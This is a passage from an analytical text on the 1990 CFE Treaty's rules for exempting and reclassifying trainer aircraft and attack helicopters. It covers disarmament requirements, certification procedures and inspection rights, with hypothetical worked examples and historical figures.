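Even with a clear definition, inspectors would still have to identify the weapons it covered. *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited research center, argues that traditional methods can detect unmanned weapons only if they have unique military features that their owners cannot alter. A Reaper on a runway might meet that condition, but a small drone with a removable bomb rack would not.

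### Primary trainers

The treaty exempted primary trainers from the definition of combat aircraft. Their working definition allowed "limited" armament for basic weapons training, but it set no limit on the number of pylons or the weight of weapons.

According to Houser, NATO had proposed stricter rules in February 1990 that would have barred states from adding weapons to existing primary trainers and required future ones to be unarmed for combat. Neither rule appears in the working definition. States did have to report the type of any armament on each primary trainer, which they did not have to do for combat aircraft.

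Some of the exempt trainers had close relatives that counted, as the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the Protocol on Existing Types shows:

| Counted as a combat aircraft | Exempt as a primary trainer | How they were related |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Jet A | Alpha Jet E | Two versions of one aircraft |
| F-5 | T-38 | A fighter and a trainer from the same American design family |
| MB-339 | MB-326 | An Italian trainer and its predecessor |

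France and Germany built the Alpha Jet together. Germany used the A version to support ground troops, and France used the E version as a trainer. According to Military Periscope's *Alpha Jet attack aircraft*, the two differed only in their avionics and the shape of the nose, and export versions combined both roles. An inspector could therefore tell the A and E versions apart by the nose, but its shape had little to do with whether the aircraft could carry bombs.

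The E version did not fit the working definition very well, because primary training normally means the early stages of learning to fly, and FlightGlobal's *Alpha Jet* describes it as an advanced trainer and light attack aircraft. According to the same report, Germany later gave Portugal 50 of its Alpha Jets and was keeping around 30 for training. Those aircraft still counted if they were A versions, even though Germany used them for the same purpose as France's exempt aircraft.

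This was awkward for NATO, which had told the Warsaw Pact that an aircraft's capability should matter and its mission should not, because the two Alpha Jets differed mainly in the mission each air force had given them. The British Hawk was also exempt, although the Royal Air Force had modified dozens of its Hawks to carry air-to-air missiles for wartime defense, a role that is hard to describe as basic weapons training.

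The Warsaw Pact benefited from the same flexibility. The L-39, a Czechoslovak jet trainer, appears as a primary trainer in both columns of the list. The basic version had two underwing pylons for training with light weapons. The L-39ZA had four pylons and a 23 mm cannon under the fuselage, and its builders intended it for light attack as well as training.

The list separates the versions of the Alpha Jet but has only one entry for the L-39. It also lacks the type rule that applies to combat aircraft, so the text does not settle whether the exemption covered the L-39ZA. A state that owned the L-39ZA could point to the name on the list, and another state could reply that a cannon and four pylons were more than "limited" armament, but it had no threshold to cite. The Syrian air force later used armed L-39s to attack ground targets in the country's civil war, which suggests that the objection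 would have been reasonable.

The exemption probably did little harm in 1990. Light trainers were slower than most fighters and carried fewer weapons, so relying on them for a surprise attack would have been very risky. The negotiators also needed some exemption, because otherwise air forces would have had to give up fighters to keep their training aircraft.

### Which trainers could leave the count

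Two-seat versions of Soviet combat aircraft were harder to classify. Air forces used them mainly to train pilots for the single-seat version, but many could also carry weapons. Under the rule on versions, they counted as combat aircraft even if they were unarmed.

The compromise was to let states remove some of them from the count by certifying that they were unarmed, after disarming them if necessary. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) describes this as one of several special exemptions. The rules are in the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions* (1990), which the treaty calls the Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification. Seven models were eligible:

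- the Su-15U and Su-17U
- the MiG-15U, MiG-21U, MiG-23U and MiG-25U
- the UIL-28, a trainer version of the Il-28 light bomber

The protocol does not define "combat-capable trainer". The negotiators generally understood that a two-cockpit version of a single-cockpit aircraft was a candidate, and then bargained over which models to name.

States could update the lists in the Protocol on Existing Types, but the list of trainers eligible for reclassification was "final and not subject to revision". The MiG-29UB, a two-seat MiG-29 without the fighter's radar, was not on that list, so it counted as a MiG-29 even if its owner disarmed it. The same seems to have been true of Poland's two-seat Su-22s. The Su-22 was an export version of the Su-17, but the treaty listed them as separate types, and only the Su-17's trainer was eligible.

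A closed list was the simplest way to keep the exemption from growing. If states could have added models, the Soviet Union might have asked to exempt the MiG-29UB once it had reclassified the older trainers, and the Joint Consultative Group would have had to argue about each request. However, the closed list also kept some equally harmless aircraft in the count.

Each state could reclassify at most 550 aircraft, including no more than 130 MiG-25Us, and had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to do so. The protocol does not explain the tighter limit on MiG-25Us. NATO may have been more worried about MiG-25 trainers returning to military use because the MiG-25 was much faster than the other eligible aircraft and also served as a reconnaissance aircraft.

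The cap of 550 aircraft per country was generous. The six members of the eastern group could in principle have removed 3,300 aircraft, about twice as many as they had to eliminate. But the cap could have constrained only the Soviet Union, because none of the others had anywhere near 550 two-seat trainers.

NATO members chose not to use the procedure, and none of the seven models was a Western design. NATO members generally trained pilots for new fighters in two-seat versions of modern aircraft such as the F-16. These could also fight, so disarming one would have meant giving up a valuable combat aircraft. The eastern trainers were versions of older aircraft and had limited value in combat.

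NATO also had no need for the exemption. According to *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, its members declared 5,939 combat aircraft when they signed the treaty, 861 below their ceiling. If they had been over it, they might have been willing to disarm some old two-seaters. Germany had acquired MiG-21s from East Germany, but it had little reason to spend money on converting the trainer versions.

### Disarming an aircraft

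Disarming had to leave the aircraft unable to use any weapon, and unable to operate electronic warfare or reconnaissance systems. The owner had to remove four groups of components:

- fittings made specifically for weapons, such as special hardpoints (the points where weapons attach), launching devices and mounting areas
- the units and panels used to select, arm and fire or launch weapons
- aiming equipment and weapon guidance systems, unless they were an integral part of the navigation and flight controls
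- electronic warfare and reconnaissance equipment, including its antennas

Some hardpoints were part of the aircraft's structure, and removing them could have damaged the wing. The owner could leave those in place but had to make them unusable for weapons. A general-purpose hardpoint, which might also hold a fuel tank, could stay in use once the owner had disabled any parts designed only for the prohibited equipment.

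The owner also had to remove the wiring for the weapons, electronic warfare and reconnaissance systems. If that was not technically practicable, it could cut out sections of the wiring in accessible areas. Under the protocol, each state could choose its own tools and methods.

These requirements were stricter than those for the MT-LB, the Soviet tractor that stopped being counted after its owner removed some seats and welded in ammunition racks. Putting a weapon back on a disarmed trainer would have required wiring, control panels and aiming equipment as well as a pylon. But the protocol did not require the owner to destroy the removed parts. An air force that still flew single-seat MiG-21s could have kept some of those parts as spares, and its mechanics would have known how the systems fitted together.

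The exception for navigation equipment was a smaller weakness. If one computer both helped the pilot navigate and calculated when to release a bomb, the owner could argue that it should stay. That probably mattered little on aircraft this old, especially after the owner had cut the wiring to the weapons.

Some aircraft of the seven models had none of the prohibited components, and the owner needed only to certify these as unarmed. The route depended on the individual aircraft, so an air force could disarm and certify one MiG-21U and only certify another. Aircraft certified by either route counted toward the cap of 550. Under the rule on versions, an aircraft that had never carried a weapon still counted as a combat aircraft until its owner completed the certification.

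### One MiG-21U, from counted to uncounted

Suppose an eastern state has 260 combat aircraft, including 30 MiG-21Us, and its maximum level is 235 (the numbers are invented). It has to cut its total by 25. It could scrap 25 old fighters, but it disarms 25 of the trainers instead.

A MiG-21U that can carry bombs or missiles under its wings counts as one combat aircraft on the day the treaty is signed, just like a single-seat MiG-21. By the time the treaty enters into force, the state must include it in the number of MiG-21Us that it tells the other states it intends to disarm.

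Technicians then remove the weapon pylons, launch rails, gunsight, switches for selecting and firing weapons, and any electronic warfare equipment. They disable the built-in attachment points and pull out the weapon wiring, or cut it where they can reach it. The aircraft can still fly at supersonic speed, and students can use it to learn to handle a MiG-21, but it has no working means of aiming or releasing a weapon.

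The aircraft still counts as a combat aircraft until the state has certified it and the other parties have had a chance to inspect it and object. After that, it is an unarmed trainer. The state must still report it and allow inspections, but it no longer counts toward the ceiling.

After the 25 conversions, the state has 235 counted combat aircraft and 25 unarmed trainers. It has met its obligation without scrapping any aircraft, and all its fighters are still armed. If it had missed the 40-month deadline, it would have had to use another reduction method, such as destroying the surplus aircraft.

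### How many aircraft states reclassified

The number of aircraft each state actually reclassified is harder to establish than the cap. The protocol required governments to tell one another how many aircraft of each model they planned to reclassify, but it did not require them to publish the figures. The final number could also differ from the planned one, because a state might decide that an old trainer was not worth reclassifying.

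The eastern states declared 8,372 combat aircraft at signature, 1,572 above their ceiling, according to *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*. If the Soviet Union had reclassified all 550 aircraft it was allowed to, that would have covered about 35 percent of the surplus. A fall in a state's declared holdings does not by itself show how many trainers it disarmed, because the state could also have destroyed aircraft, converted them into target drones or used them on the ground to train mechanics.

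## Attack helicopters, support helicopters and recategorization

The ceiling of 2,000 attack helicopters for each group covered only those that could use guided weapons, mainly antitank missiles. A state could therefore stop counting a helicopter without removing its guns, bombs and unguided rockets, although it had to remove all weapons from a trainer aircraft before excluding it from the count.

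A helicopter with guided missiles can hit a tank from several kilometers away, while unguided rockets scatter and work better against trucks and infantry. The Soviet army's chief of staff, General V. Lobov, claimed in 1989 that the 87 attack and utility helicopters of one American mechanized division could destroy more than 550 tanks in a single operation. He also worried that NATO could use its aircraft and helicopters to begin a large offensive without mobilizing first. Koulik and Kokoski (1991) report his remarks in *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They write that helicopters were one of the hardest subjects in the negotiations because the same airframe could serve for combat, military support or civilian work.

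### Four classes of helicopter

| Class | Main feature | Examples | Counted toward the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized attack | Designed primarily to use guided weapons | AH-1 Cobra, AH-64 Apache, A-129 Mangusta, Mi-24 | Yes |
| Multi-purpose attack | Designed for several military jobs and equipped to use guided weapons | Lynx, Gazelle, missile-armed Mi-8 | Yes |
| Combat support | Military helicopter that does not qualify as an attack helicopter | Blackhawk, Mi-6, other Mi-8s | No |
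| Unarmed transport | Not equipped to use weapons | Mi-26, Dauphin | No |

Article II defined an attack helicopter as a combat helicopter equipped to use guided weapons against armor, other ground targets or aircraft, with an integrated fire control and aiming system for those weapons. Such a system consists of the sights, electronics and controls that let the crew aim the weapon and, with many missiles, steer it. A helicopter with missile rails but no way to aim the missiles did not qualify.

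The test made no exception for missiles carried only for self-defense, so a scout helicopter with two small air-to-air missiles and a sight for them counted as an attack helicopter.

A support helicopter could still be heavily armed. According to commonly published figures, one version of the Soviet Mi-8 carried up to 192 unguided rockets, a machine gun and four antitank missiles. Without the missiles and their equipment, it no longer counted toward the ceiling, although it could still fire all 192 rockets. The American UH-1, which Lobov had included in his calculation, did not count either.

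Some types, such as the Chinook and the Puma, appear on the lists of both support and unarmed transport helicopters. This overlap did not affect the ceiling, because neither class counted toward it.

Some NATO countries wanted the treaty to limit the largest transport helicopter, the Soviet Mi-26, which can carry about 80 soldiers. It was described at the time as "practically an armoured personnel carrier in the air". Koulik and Kokoski explain that NATO dropped the issue partly because of inspections. The Soviet Union had Mi-26s all over its territory, so limiting them would have opened to inspection many sites that held no other limited weapons, and the parties would have had to allow more inspections. The Mi-26 instead went on the list of unarmed transport helicopters, so states had to report it but could own any number.

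### Why specialized types always counted

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Categorisation of Combat Helicopters* (1990), which the treaty calls the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization, set the rules for changing a helicopter's class. It placed every model and version of a specialized attack helicopter in that class and allowed only multi-purpose helicopters to move to the support class. An Apache therefore still counted as an attack helicopter even if an army removed all its missiles, sights and wiring. The army could take it out of the count by destroying it or, within small quotas, by putting it on display or using it for training on the ground.

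The rule was a small burden for the owners of most of these types because, as Koulik and Kokoski observed, modern attack helicopters lack the internal space to carry troops or cargo. An Apache without its missiles would have been an expensive gunship with few other uses, and an owner who kept one would most likely have done so to put the missiles back.

The Mi-24 fits this reasoning less well, because it has a cabin for about eight soldiers. The Soviet Union could have argued that it was designed for several jobs and belonged with the multi-purpose types. But that would have created a large loophole. The protocol set no limit on how many multi-purpose helicopters a state could recategorize, so the Soviet Union could have removed the missile equipment from hundreds of Mi-24s and kept them as armored gunships outside the ceiling.

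The rule also applied to versions that had never carried missiles, so the Mi-24U, a training version, counted as an attack helicopter. The Soviet Union could disarm a two-seat MiG-21 to remove it from the count, but it could not remove a Mi-24U this way.

### The exception for 100 Mi-24s

The protocol made one exception. The Soviet Union alone could keep a combined total of up to 100 Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters outside the ceiling if they were equipped for reconnaissance, spotting targets, or taking chemical, biological or radiological samples. Any above that limit counted as specialized attack helicopters "regardless of how they are equipped".

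According to published descriptions, the Mi-24R had mechanical scoops for soil samples on its wingtips, where other Mi-24s have missile launchers. The Mi-24K carried a large camera and equipment for directing artillery fire. Both versions lacked the usual missile guidance equipment but could still carry a gun and rockets. They were therefore equipped like support helicopters, and would probably have qualified as such if the Mi-24 had been a multi-purpose type.

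NATO acknowledged that there were few of these helicopters but opposed the exception because the Soviet Union could quickly convert them to attack helicopters. They already had the Mi-24's armor, wings and engines, and Soviet mechanics could take parts from hundreds of ordinary Mi-24s.

The exception for 100 helicopters mattered more to Moscow than its size suggests, because the Soviet Union was already close to its limit. It declared 1,481 attack helicopters in November 1990, 19 below its limit of 1,500, according to the figures in Koulik and Kokoski. If that total excluded the exempt helicopters and the Soviet Union had all 100 of them, counting them would have put it 81 over the limit. It would then have had to give up attack helicopters, the one category in which its forces had not historically exceeded the treaty's limit for a single state.

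States still had to report the exempt helicopters, and inspectors could look inside them. The 1999 adaptation agreement would have kept the arrangement. The OSCE text has states report Mi-24Rs and Mi-24Ks on a separate line and refers to the original exception.

### Types on two lists

The negotiators could not classify multi-purpose helicopters by name alone. The German army, for instance, flew one version of the BO-105 with six antitank missiles and another for liaison and observation. The BO-105 therefore appears on both the attack and support lists in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the Protocol on Existing Types, as do the A-109, the Alouette III, the OH-58 Kiowa, the Wessex, the Mi-8 and the Romanian IAR-316.

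Each government had to sort its own helicopters of these types by their equipment. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization*, which the White House sent to the Senate, explains that "categorize" in the protocol in effect means "declare". A government classified each helicopter by reporting its class in the annual data exchange. The rules a government had to follow depended on what else it owned.

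- **A state with both attack and support versions of a type** had to count every helicopter that had any of the listed features for guided weapons. It could declare the others as support helicopters.
- **A state with only support versions of a type on both lists** could declare all of them as support helicopters.

The first rule, for mixed fleets, was stricter than the definition of an attack helicopter. The definition required both the ability to use guided weapons and a system for aiming them, but under the rule either feature was enough. An Mi-8 that still had its missile wiring but no launcher or sight would probably not meet the definition, yet a state that also flew missile-armed Mi-8s had to count it.

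The stricter rule was probably meant to stop a state from preparing a large fleet for missiles and moving a few sets of launchers between helicopters. A state with no missile-armed Mi-8s would have had no launchers to move, so leftover wiring was less worrying. But if it later bought a single missile-armed Mi-8, the stricter rule would apply to its whole Mi-8 fleet.

A state could also choose to count a helicopter that had no guided-weapon features, even though this used up a place under the ceiling. It may have done so because it planned to add missiles later, or because a larger declared fleet might help it claim a larger share of its group's ceiling.

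The Gazelle, the Lynx and the Scout appear only on the attack list, so the second rule did not cover them. The UK Ministry of Defence declared 45 Gazelles as attack helicopters at the start of 2017, up from 24 a year earlier, which was the main reason its total in that category rose by 20 percent. The British army used its Gazelles mostly for observation and liaison, usually without missiles, so the increase probably added very little to its ability to destroy tanks. Britain could have tried to recategorize them, but it had little reason to because it had about half as many attack helicopters as in 2007.

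### Removing the guided weapons

A state could move a declared multi-purpose attack helicopter to the support class only by recategorizing it. The state had to certify the helicopter, and had to convert it first if it had any of the guided-weapon features.

To convert a helicopter, the owner first removed the fittings made specifically for guided weapons, such as missile launchers and special hardpoints. The rules for built-in and general-purpose hardpoints were much the same as those for trainer aircraft, except that the general-purpose ones could still carry rocket pods.

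The owner then had to remove all integrated fire control and aiming systems for guided weapons, including the wiring. In one respect this was stricter than the procedure for trainer aircraft, whose owners could leave some wiring in place if it was impractical to reach. The helicopter protocol also had no exception for equipment that was part of the navigation system.

It was much more lenient about everything else. Guns, unguided rockets and their sights could remain, as could reconnaissance and electronic warfare equipment.

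Some sights were hard to classify under these rules. Several multi-purpose helicopters had a magnified roof sight that the crew used both to guide missiles and to watch the ground. A state could have removed the missile guidance unit and argued that the rest of the sight was now observation equipment. The protocol does not cover this case, so other states would have had to decide whether to object.

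Each helicopter also had to have its original manufacturer's serial number permanently stamped into a main structural part of the airframe. Without this, a state could have shown inspectors one converted helicopter several times under different numbers. The numbers painted on the outside could not reliably identify a helicopter, because Warsaw Pact air forces had routinely used the same number in the same color on more than one aircraft, as Koulik and Kokoski noted. A metal plate would have been better than paint, but mechanics could have unscrewed it and moved it to another helicopter.

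The owner had to give the other parties diagrams and photographs of the parts it was removing, and they could inspect the finished helicopters and object before the change took effect.

### Sixty Mi-8s, before and after

For example, a hypothetical eastern state owns 40 Mi-24s and 60 Mi-8s. Of the Mi-8s, 24 can fire antitank missiles and 36 have no equipment for guided weapons. The state declares 30 of those 36 as support helicopters but reports the other six as attack helicopters because it once planned to arm them.

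The state's limit is 54 attack helicopters. All 40 of its Mi-24s and 30 of its Mi-8s count toward that limit, a total of 70, so it has to remove 16 from the count. It converts and certifies ten of the missile-armed Mi-8s, and certifies the six it never armed.

| Mi-8s in the fleet | Number | Counted before | Counted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-armed, unchanged | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Missile-armed, then converted and certified | 10 | 10 | 0 |
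| No guided-weapon equipment, declared as attack | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| No guided-weapon equipment, declared as support | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 14 |

With 14 Mi-8s and 40 Mi-24s, the state has exactly 54 attack helicopters. It still flies all 100 aircraft and has removed missile equipment from only ten of them. The six certifications changed its declared total without affecting its military strength, because those Mi-8s already lacked missile equipment.

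If the Mi-8 had been a specialized type, all 60 would have counted, putting the state 46 over its limit. It would have had to scrap much of its transport fleet to meet a ceiling on antitank helicopters. If none of its Mi-8s had been armed with missiles, it could have declared all 60 as support helicopters from the start.

### How many helicopters states recategorized

It is uncertain which states recategorized helicopters, and how many. As with the reclassified trainers, governments had to notify one another but did not have to publish the figures.

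The totals at signature suggest that few states needed the procedure. NATO members declared 1,594 attack helicopters in November 1990 and the eastern group 1,662, so both groups were already well below 2,000. Only three countries were above the national levels that their alliances had planned for them:

| Country | Declared, November 1990 | Planned level | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 418 | 352 | 66 |
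| Italy | 168 | 142 | 26 |
| Netherlands | 91 | 69 | 22 |

The three excesses add up to 114 helicopters, but the number recategorized may have been different. These countries could also have destroyed helicopters or arranged for a larger share of NATO's ceiling, and other states could have recategorized helicopters to make room for new attack helicopters. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successors had to divide its limit of 1,500, so a country could have had a surplus even though the Soviet Union as a whole had none.

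The Dutch figure is surprising because in 1990 the Dutch air force flew Alouette IIIs and BO-105s, generally without missiles, and it did not receive its first Apaches until the mid-1990s. It had apparently declared helicopters as attack helicopters that it could have declared as support helicopters. If so, it could have eliminated its excess by certification alone, without removing any parts. Recategorization therefore did not necessarily reduce a helicopter's capability.

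### How easily a state could put the missiles back

Parts were not much of an obstacle to rearming a helicopter. As with the disarmed trainers, a state could keep what it removed and might still have had mechanics who had worked on armed versions. Launchers bolt on quickly, but rewiring would have taken longer because workers had to run the wires through the airframe, connect them to the cockpit and test them with the sight. A well-equipped workshop could probably have refitted one helicopter in days or weeks, depending on the type.

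The treaty's other two main cases of modification were the MT-LB tractor and the disarmed trainer. Reversing a helicopter's conversion was harder than putting seats back into the tractor, but probably easier than rearming the trainer, which had lost the equipment for every kind of weapon. A converted helicopter still had working hardpoints, and its crew still practiced attacking ground targets.

Refitting a whole fleet would have been more difficult, because the army would have needed hundreds of missiles and crews trained to use them. The refitted helicopters would also have been mediocre. Any transport helicopter can carry weapons, as Koulik and Kokoski pointed out, but it fights very differently from a purpose-built attack helicopter. A Mi-8 is larger than a Mi-24, less well armored and easier to hit.

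Most states also had no need to cheat in this way in the 1990s. Each group had more than 300 unused places, so a government that wanted more missile-armed helicopters could often have declared them openly, perhaps after asking an ally for part of its share. The Soviet Union had the strongest motive because it had only 19 places to spare. It could have gained more from rearming its exempt Mi-24s than from rearming the same number of Mi-8s, so NATO's early objection to exempting them was reasonable, even though the parties capped the exemption at 100 helicopters.

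Newer weapons are a bigger problem for the treaty's test. Several armies now have kits that turn an unguided rocket into a laser-guided one. A helicopter can fire these rockets from a pod on a general-purpose hardpoint while soldiers on the ground or a drone point the laser at the target. The helicopter then uses a guided weapon without a special launcher and arguably without an integrated aiming system. It might therefore pass as a support helicopter, and an inspector who checked it for launchers, sights and wiring would find nothing to remove.

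## How a change of status was certified and inspected

States used nearly the same certification procedure to remove trainer aircraft and multi-purpose attack helicopters from the count. The owning state explained the modification to the other parties in advance, announced when and where it would certify the aircraft, let inspectors look inside them and reported the result. The other parties then had 30 days to object.

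The protocols on trainers and helicopters cover the start and end of this process. Section IX of the treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, available online from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the rules for the inspection itself.

### The information package

An inspector cannot easily confirm that a part is missing without knowing where it used to be. The owner therefore had to send every other party an information package at least 42 days before starting work on the first aircraft of a model. The package contained:

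- a block diagram of the main weapon components, showing what each one did and how they were connected
- a general description of the work, with a list of the components that the owner would remove
- two photographs for each component, one with the part in place and one of the same spot without it

The owner had to supply the "after" photographs six weeks before it disarmed its first aircraft. Presumably it had to remove the parts from one aircraft, photograph it and put them back, or photograph an aircraft that had never had them.

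Aircraft that had never carried weapons had no parts to photograph, so the Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification required the owner to supply the same information about an armed version of the type. This showed inspectors which parts should be absent. The Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization has no matching rule, though it required a package, when the treaty entered into force, from any state that declared both attack and support versions of one type. A state that had declared all its helicopters of a type as attack helicopters, although none had missile equipment, could apparently certify them without sending a package. This may have applied to the Netherlands' Alouette IIIs and BO-105s.

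### Notices and deadlines

The owner had to announce a certification at least 15 days ahead. The notice gave the dates, the site's coordinates, and each aircraft's model, serial number, previous unit and future unit. It also gave the inspectors' point of entry into the country and the latest time they could arrive.

A government that wanted to send inspectors to a certification had to give at least 96 hours' notice, compared with 36 hours for an ordinary site inspection. Short notice at ordinary sites left little time to move or hide equipment. It served no such purpose at a certification, because the equipment's owner had chosen the place and date.

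The owner had to send a completion notice within seven days of finishing, again listing the serial numbers and the units that would receive the aircraft. The table applies these rules to the hypothetical state that disarmed 25 MiG-21Us. The days on which the state acts are invented.

| Day | Event | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The state sends the information package | At least 42 days before work on the first aircraft |
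| 43 | Technicians start on the first aircraft | |
| 60 | The state announces a certification for days 75 and 76 | At least 15 days before |
| 70 | Another party announces an inspection team | At least 96 hours before arrival |
| 74 | The team enters the country | By the time given in the state's notice |
| 75–76 | Inspectors examine the aircraft | Up to two days at the site |
| 83 | The state sends the completion notice | Within seven days |
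| 113 | The 25 aircraft leave the count | 30 days without an objection |

The process takes about 16 weeks in this example, though a later batch of MiG-21Us would take less time because the state would not need a new package. A state that waited until the last few weeks of the 40 months allowed for trainers risked missing the deadline. The protocol does not specify whether the 30 days for objections also had to fall within the 40 months. The helicopter protocol sets no deadline of its own, so a state could presumably recategorize old helicopters years later to make room for new ones.

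### At the certification site

An inspection team had up to nine members and could split into three groups. Its members could come from different countries, which was useful because the owner did not have to accept more than one team at a time. In 1993 NATO members began inviting eastern inspectors to join their teams for other kinds of inspection. If they also did this for certifications, their teams could have included Polish or Hungarian officers whose own air forces flew the same aircraft.

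The inspectors could enter the cockpit and the rest of the interior and check the serial number. They could also have the host country's escort officers remove any panel covering a place where the owner had taken out parts or wiring. The host could not refuse any of this. In most other inspections, inspectors had no right to look inside an aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, part of the material the White House sent to the Senate.

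The examination was only visual. Inspectors could bring flashlights, tape measures and cameras, but they needed the host's approval for equipment not on the treaty's list, such as instruments for testing circuits. They could require panels to be removed only where the owner had taken something out. An inspector who suspected that a second set of missile wiring ran through another part of the airframe could ask to look there but could not insist.

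Inspectors could also ask to see a helicopter's weapon components switched on. The host could refuse, but the inspectors' government could still object afterward. A demonstration might have helped with the roof sights that crews used both to guide missiles and to observe, since it could have shown whether the guidance still worked. The rule did not apply to trainers, which were supposed to have no weapon components left.

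Three groups working for two days would each have had to examine about four of the 25 MiG-21Us a day, which seems manageable. But Section IX does not limit how many aircraft a state could certify at once. With 100 aircraft, each group would have had to examine nearly 17 a day, and the team could probably have opened the panels on only a sample unless the host agreed to a longer visit.

### Checking the result but not the work

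Other states had no right to watch the conversion. At reduction sites, however, where states destroyed most of their surplus weapons, inspectors could stay for the whole process. They could mark a tank before workers cut it up and then look for the mark on the pieces.

In practice, inspectors made limited use of that right. Harahan and Kuhn (1996), who wrote the US On-Site Inspection Agency's history of the treaty's inspections, report that a team typically recorded serial numbers at the start, perhaps watched the destruction of one or two items, and left. The same team or another came at the end to check the results. Inspectors therefore lost less than it might seem by being unable to watch a conversion.

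A bigger difference was that inspectors at a certification might never have seen the aircraft armed. They had to rely on the owner's photographs and diagrams to know what it used to carry. Section IX also gave them no right to see the removed parts, which the treaty allowed the owner to keep, so they could not tell whether the owner had scrapped them.

The White House analysis gives no reason for keeping inspectors away from the work. States probably wanted to convert aircraft in their ordinary repair shops without having foreign officers there for weeks. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization* explains that the drafters chose the term "certification site" so that states would not have to declare these places as reduction sites. A state could use no more than ten reduction sites at a time, so certifying aircraft elsewhere left all ten free for destroying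 weapons.

### Visits and objections

The owner could not refuse a certification inspection, and the visit did not count against any quota. Quotas on ordinary site inspections protected armies from constant visits, and states could refuse challenge inspections, in which a team asked to search an area outside the declared sites. An owner needed less protection at a certification because it chose the date and each certified aircraft stopped counting toward its ceiling.

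States did not have to send inspectors to a certification, which was just as valid without them. If its validity had depended on a visit, a government could have blocked it by not sending a team. Some governments might also have declined to send one to save money, since the inspecting state paid for its team's travel to and from the host country.

The other parties' main protection was the right to declare an "ambiguity" within 30 days of receiving the completion notice. If any of them did, the aircraft kept counting against the treaty limits until the states resolved the matter. The protocols do not define an ambiguity or require evidence of one, and a state could object without having sent an inspector. The White House recognized that a single state could delay or even prevent a helicopter's recategorization this way. The owner could take the dispute to the Joint Consultative Group, but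 the objecting state could block a decision there too.

Elsewhere in the treaty, the need for consensus often helped the owner, as with the tank-like vehicle with a 60 mm gun. But a trainer or attack helicopter was counted from the start, so it stayed in the count if the parties couldn't agree. That seems fair, since the owner could later reverse the change, even if it allowed objections made in bad faith. An owner facing such an objection could still meet its obligation by destroying the aircraft.

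An objection stopped the change only if a state raised it within the 30-day deadline. The protocols have no procedure for returning a certified aircraft to the count if inspectors later find missile launchers on it. Other states could argue that it again met the definition of an attack helicopter, but by then the owner could block a decision in the Joint Consultative Group.

### Later inspections

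At an ordinary site inspection, inspectors could examine equipment only as closely as they needed to count and identify it. They could not demand access to an F-16, for example, to find out whether it was an A or a C model, because the Protocol on Existing Types lists only "F-16". For equipment whose status depended on what was inside, Section VI of the inspection protocol gave them more access:

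| Equipment | What inspectors could do at an ordinary site inspection |
|---|---|
| Tanks, combat aircraft and most other equipment | Look closely enough to confirm the number and type |
| Look-alikes | Have the doors or hatches opened and look in from outside |
| Certified trainers | Enter the aircraft, check the serial number and have panels removed |
| Support helicopters of a type listed as multi-purpose attack | The same, and ask to see weapon components switched on |
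| The Soviet Union's exempt Mi-24Rs and Mi-24Ks | The same as for those support helicopters |

If one of these aircraft was in a hardened shelter, the escorts could keep the inspectors out but had to bring the aircraft outside if asked.

The rule for helicopters covered every support helicopter of a type that "is or has been" on the multi-purpose attack list, including those that had never been certified. In the example of the 60 Mi-8s, the state certified only 16 of its 46 support helicopters. The other parties could check the remaining 30 for missile equipment only during an ordinary site inspection.

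But these inspections did not reach every base, because they were limited by quotas and covered only units and facilities that held equipment limited by the treaty. The completion notice identified the unit that would receive a converted helicopter, but inspectors had no right to visit that unit if it had nothing that counted toward a ceiling. The drafters seem to have seen part of the problem, because their definition of a military airfield includes one that regularly operates six or more aircraft open to internal inspection. But another paragraph makes an airfield subject to ordinary inspections only if it also has limited equipment. Read literally, the rules let a state put all its converted helicopters on a separate base, where other states could look inside them only through a challenge inspection that the host state could refuse.

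Two incidents with American ambulances show what inspectors could miss without a right to look inside. In June 1993, Ukrainian inspectors at Hohenfels, Germany, asked to see inside ambulances built on the M113 chassis. The American escort chief refused because the treaty did not cover ambulances, and the Ukrainians wrote in their report that they could not confirm what the vehicles were. A year later, at an American depot in Livorno, Italy, technicians accidentally left the doors of similar ambulances open. Hungarian inspectors saw that the vehicles had not yet been converted, and the site commander showed them papers proving that the conversion kits were on order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Multinational Teams*, a section of Harahan and Kuhn's history, describes both incidents. The United States had the right to refuse at Hohenfels, but doing so weakened its later complaints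 about Russian ambulances.

### What is known about certification inspections

There is no published count of certification inspections, and Harahan and Kuhn do not describe any individual case. Their table of American inspections from July 1992 to March 1996 lists 116 inspections at declared sites, 16 challenge inspections and 142 reduction inspections, but has no line for certifications. American teams may not have led any, or the agency may have counted them as reduction inspections, since certification was legally a way of reducing weapons. American inspectors also joined other countries' teams 290 times, but the table does not give the types of those inspections.

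Records for the other parties are worse. Until June 1994, NATO's database covered only inspections by its own members. By then, 23 months of the 40-month reduction period had passed, counting from July 1992, when the parties began applying the treaty provisionally. The inspection protocol also barred states from publishing what they learned in an inspection without the inspecting state's consent. Findings could therefore have reached the Joint Consultative Group, which met in closed session, without becoming public.

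The total reductions give a rough upper limit on how many aircraft states certified. By November 17, 1995, the parties had removed more than 2,200 combat aircraft and 370 attack helicopters from the count by all methods, including reclassification, according to Harahan and Kuhn. States therefore probably recategorized no more than about 370 helicopters by that date. Certifying that many in batches of ten would have taken only 37 certifications, compared with the more than 2,500 inspections of all kinds that the parties had carried out by then.

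The breakup of the Soviet Union created some of the demand for recategorization. The Soviet Union had been required to cut 1,461 combat aircraft and no attack helicopters. In December 1992, the successor states' declared obligations totaled 1,862 aircraft and 115 helicopters, based on figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*, another part of the same history. Recategorization would have been an inexpensive way to meet at least some of the helicopter obligations, but the history does not record how many of the 115 were recategorized.

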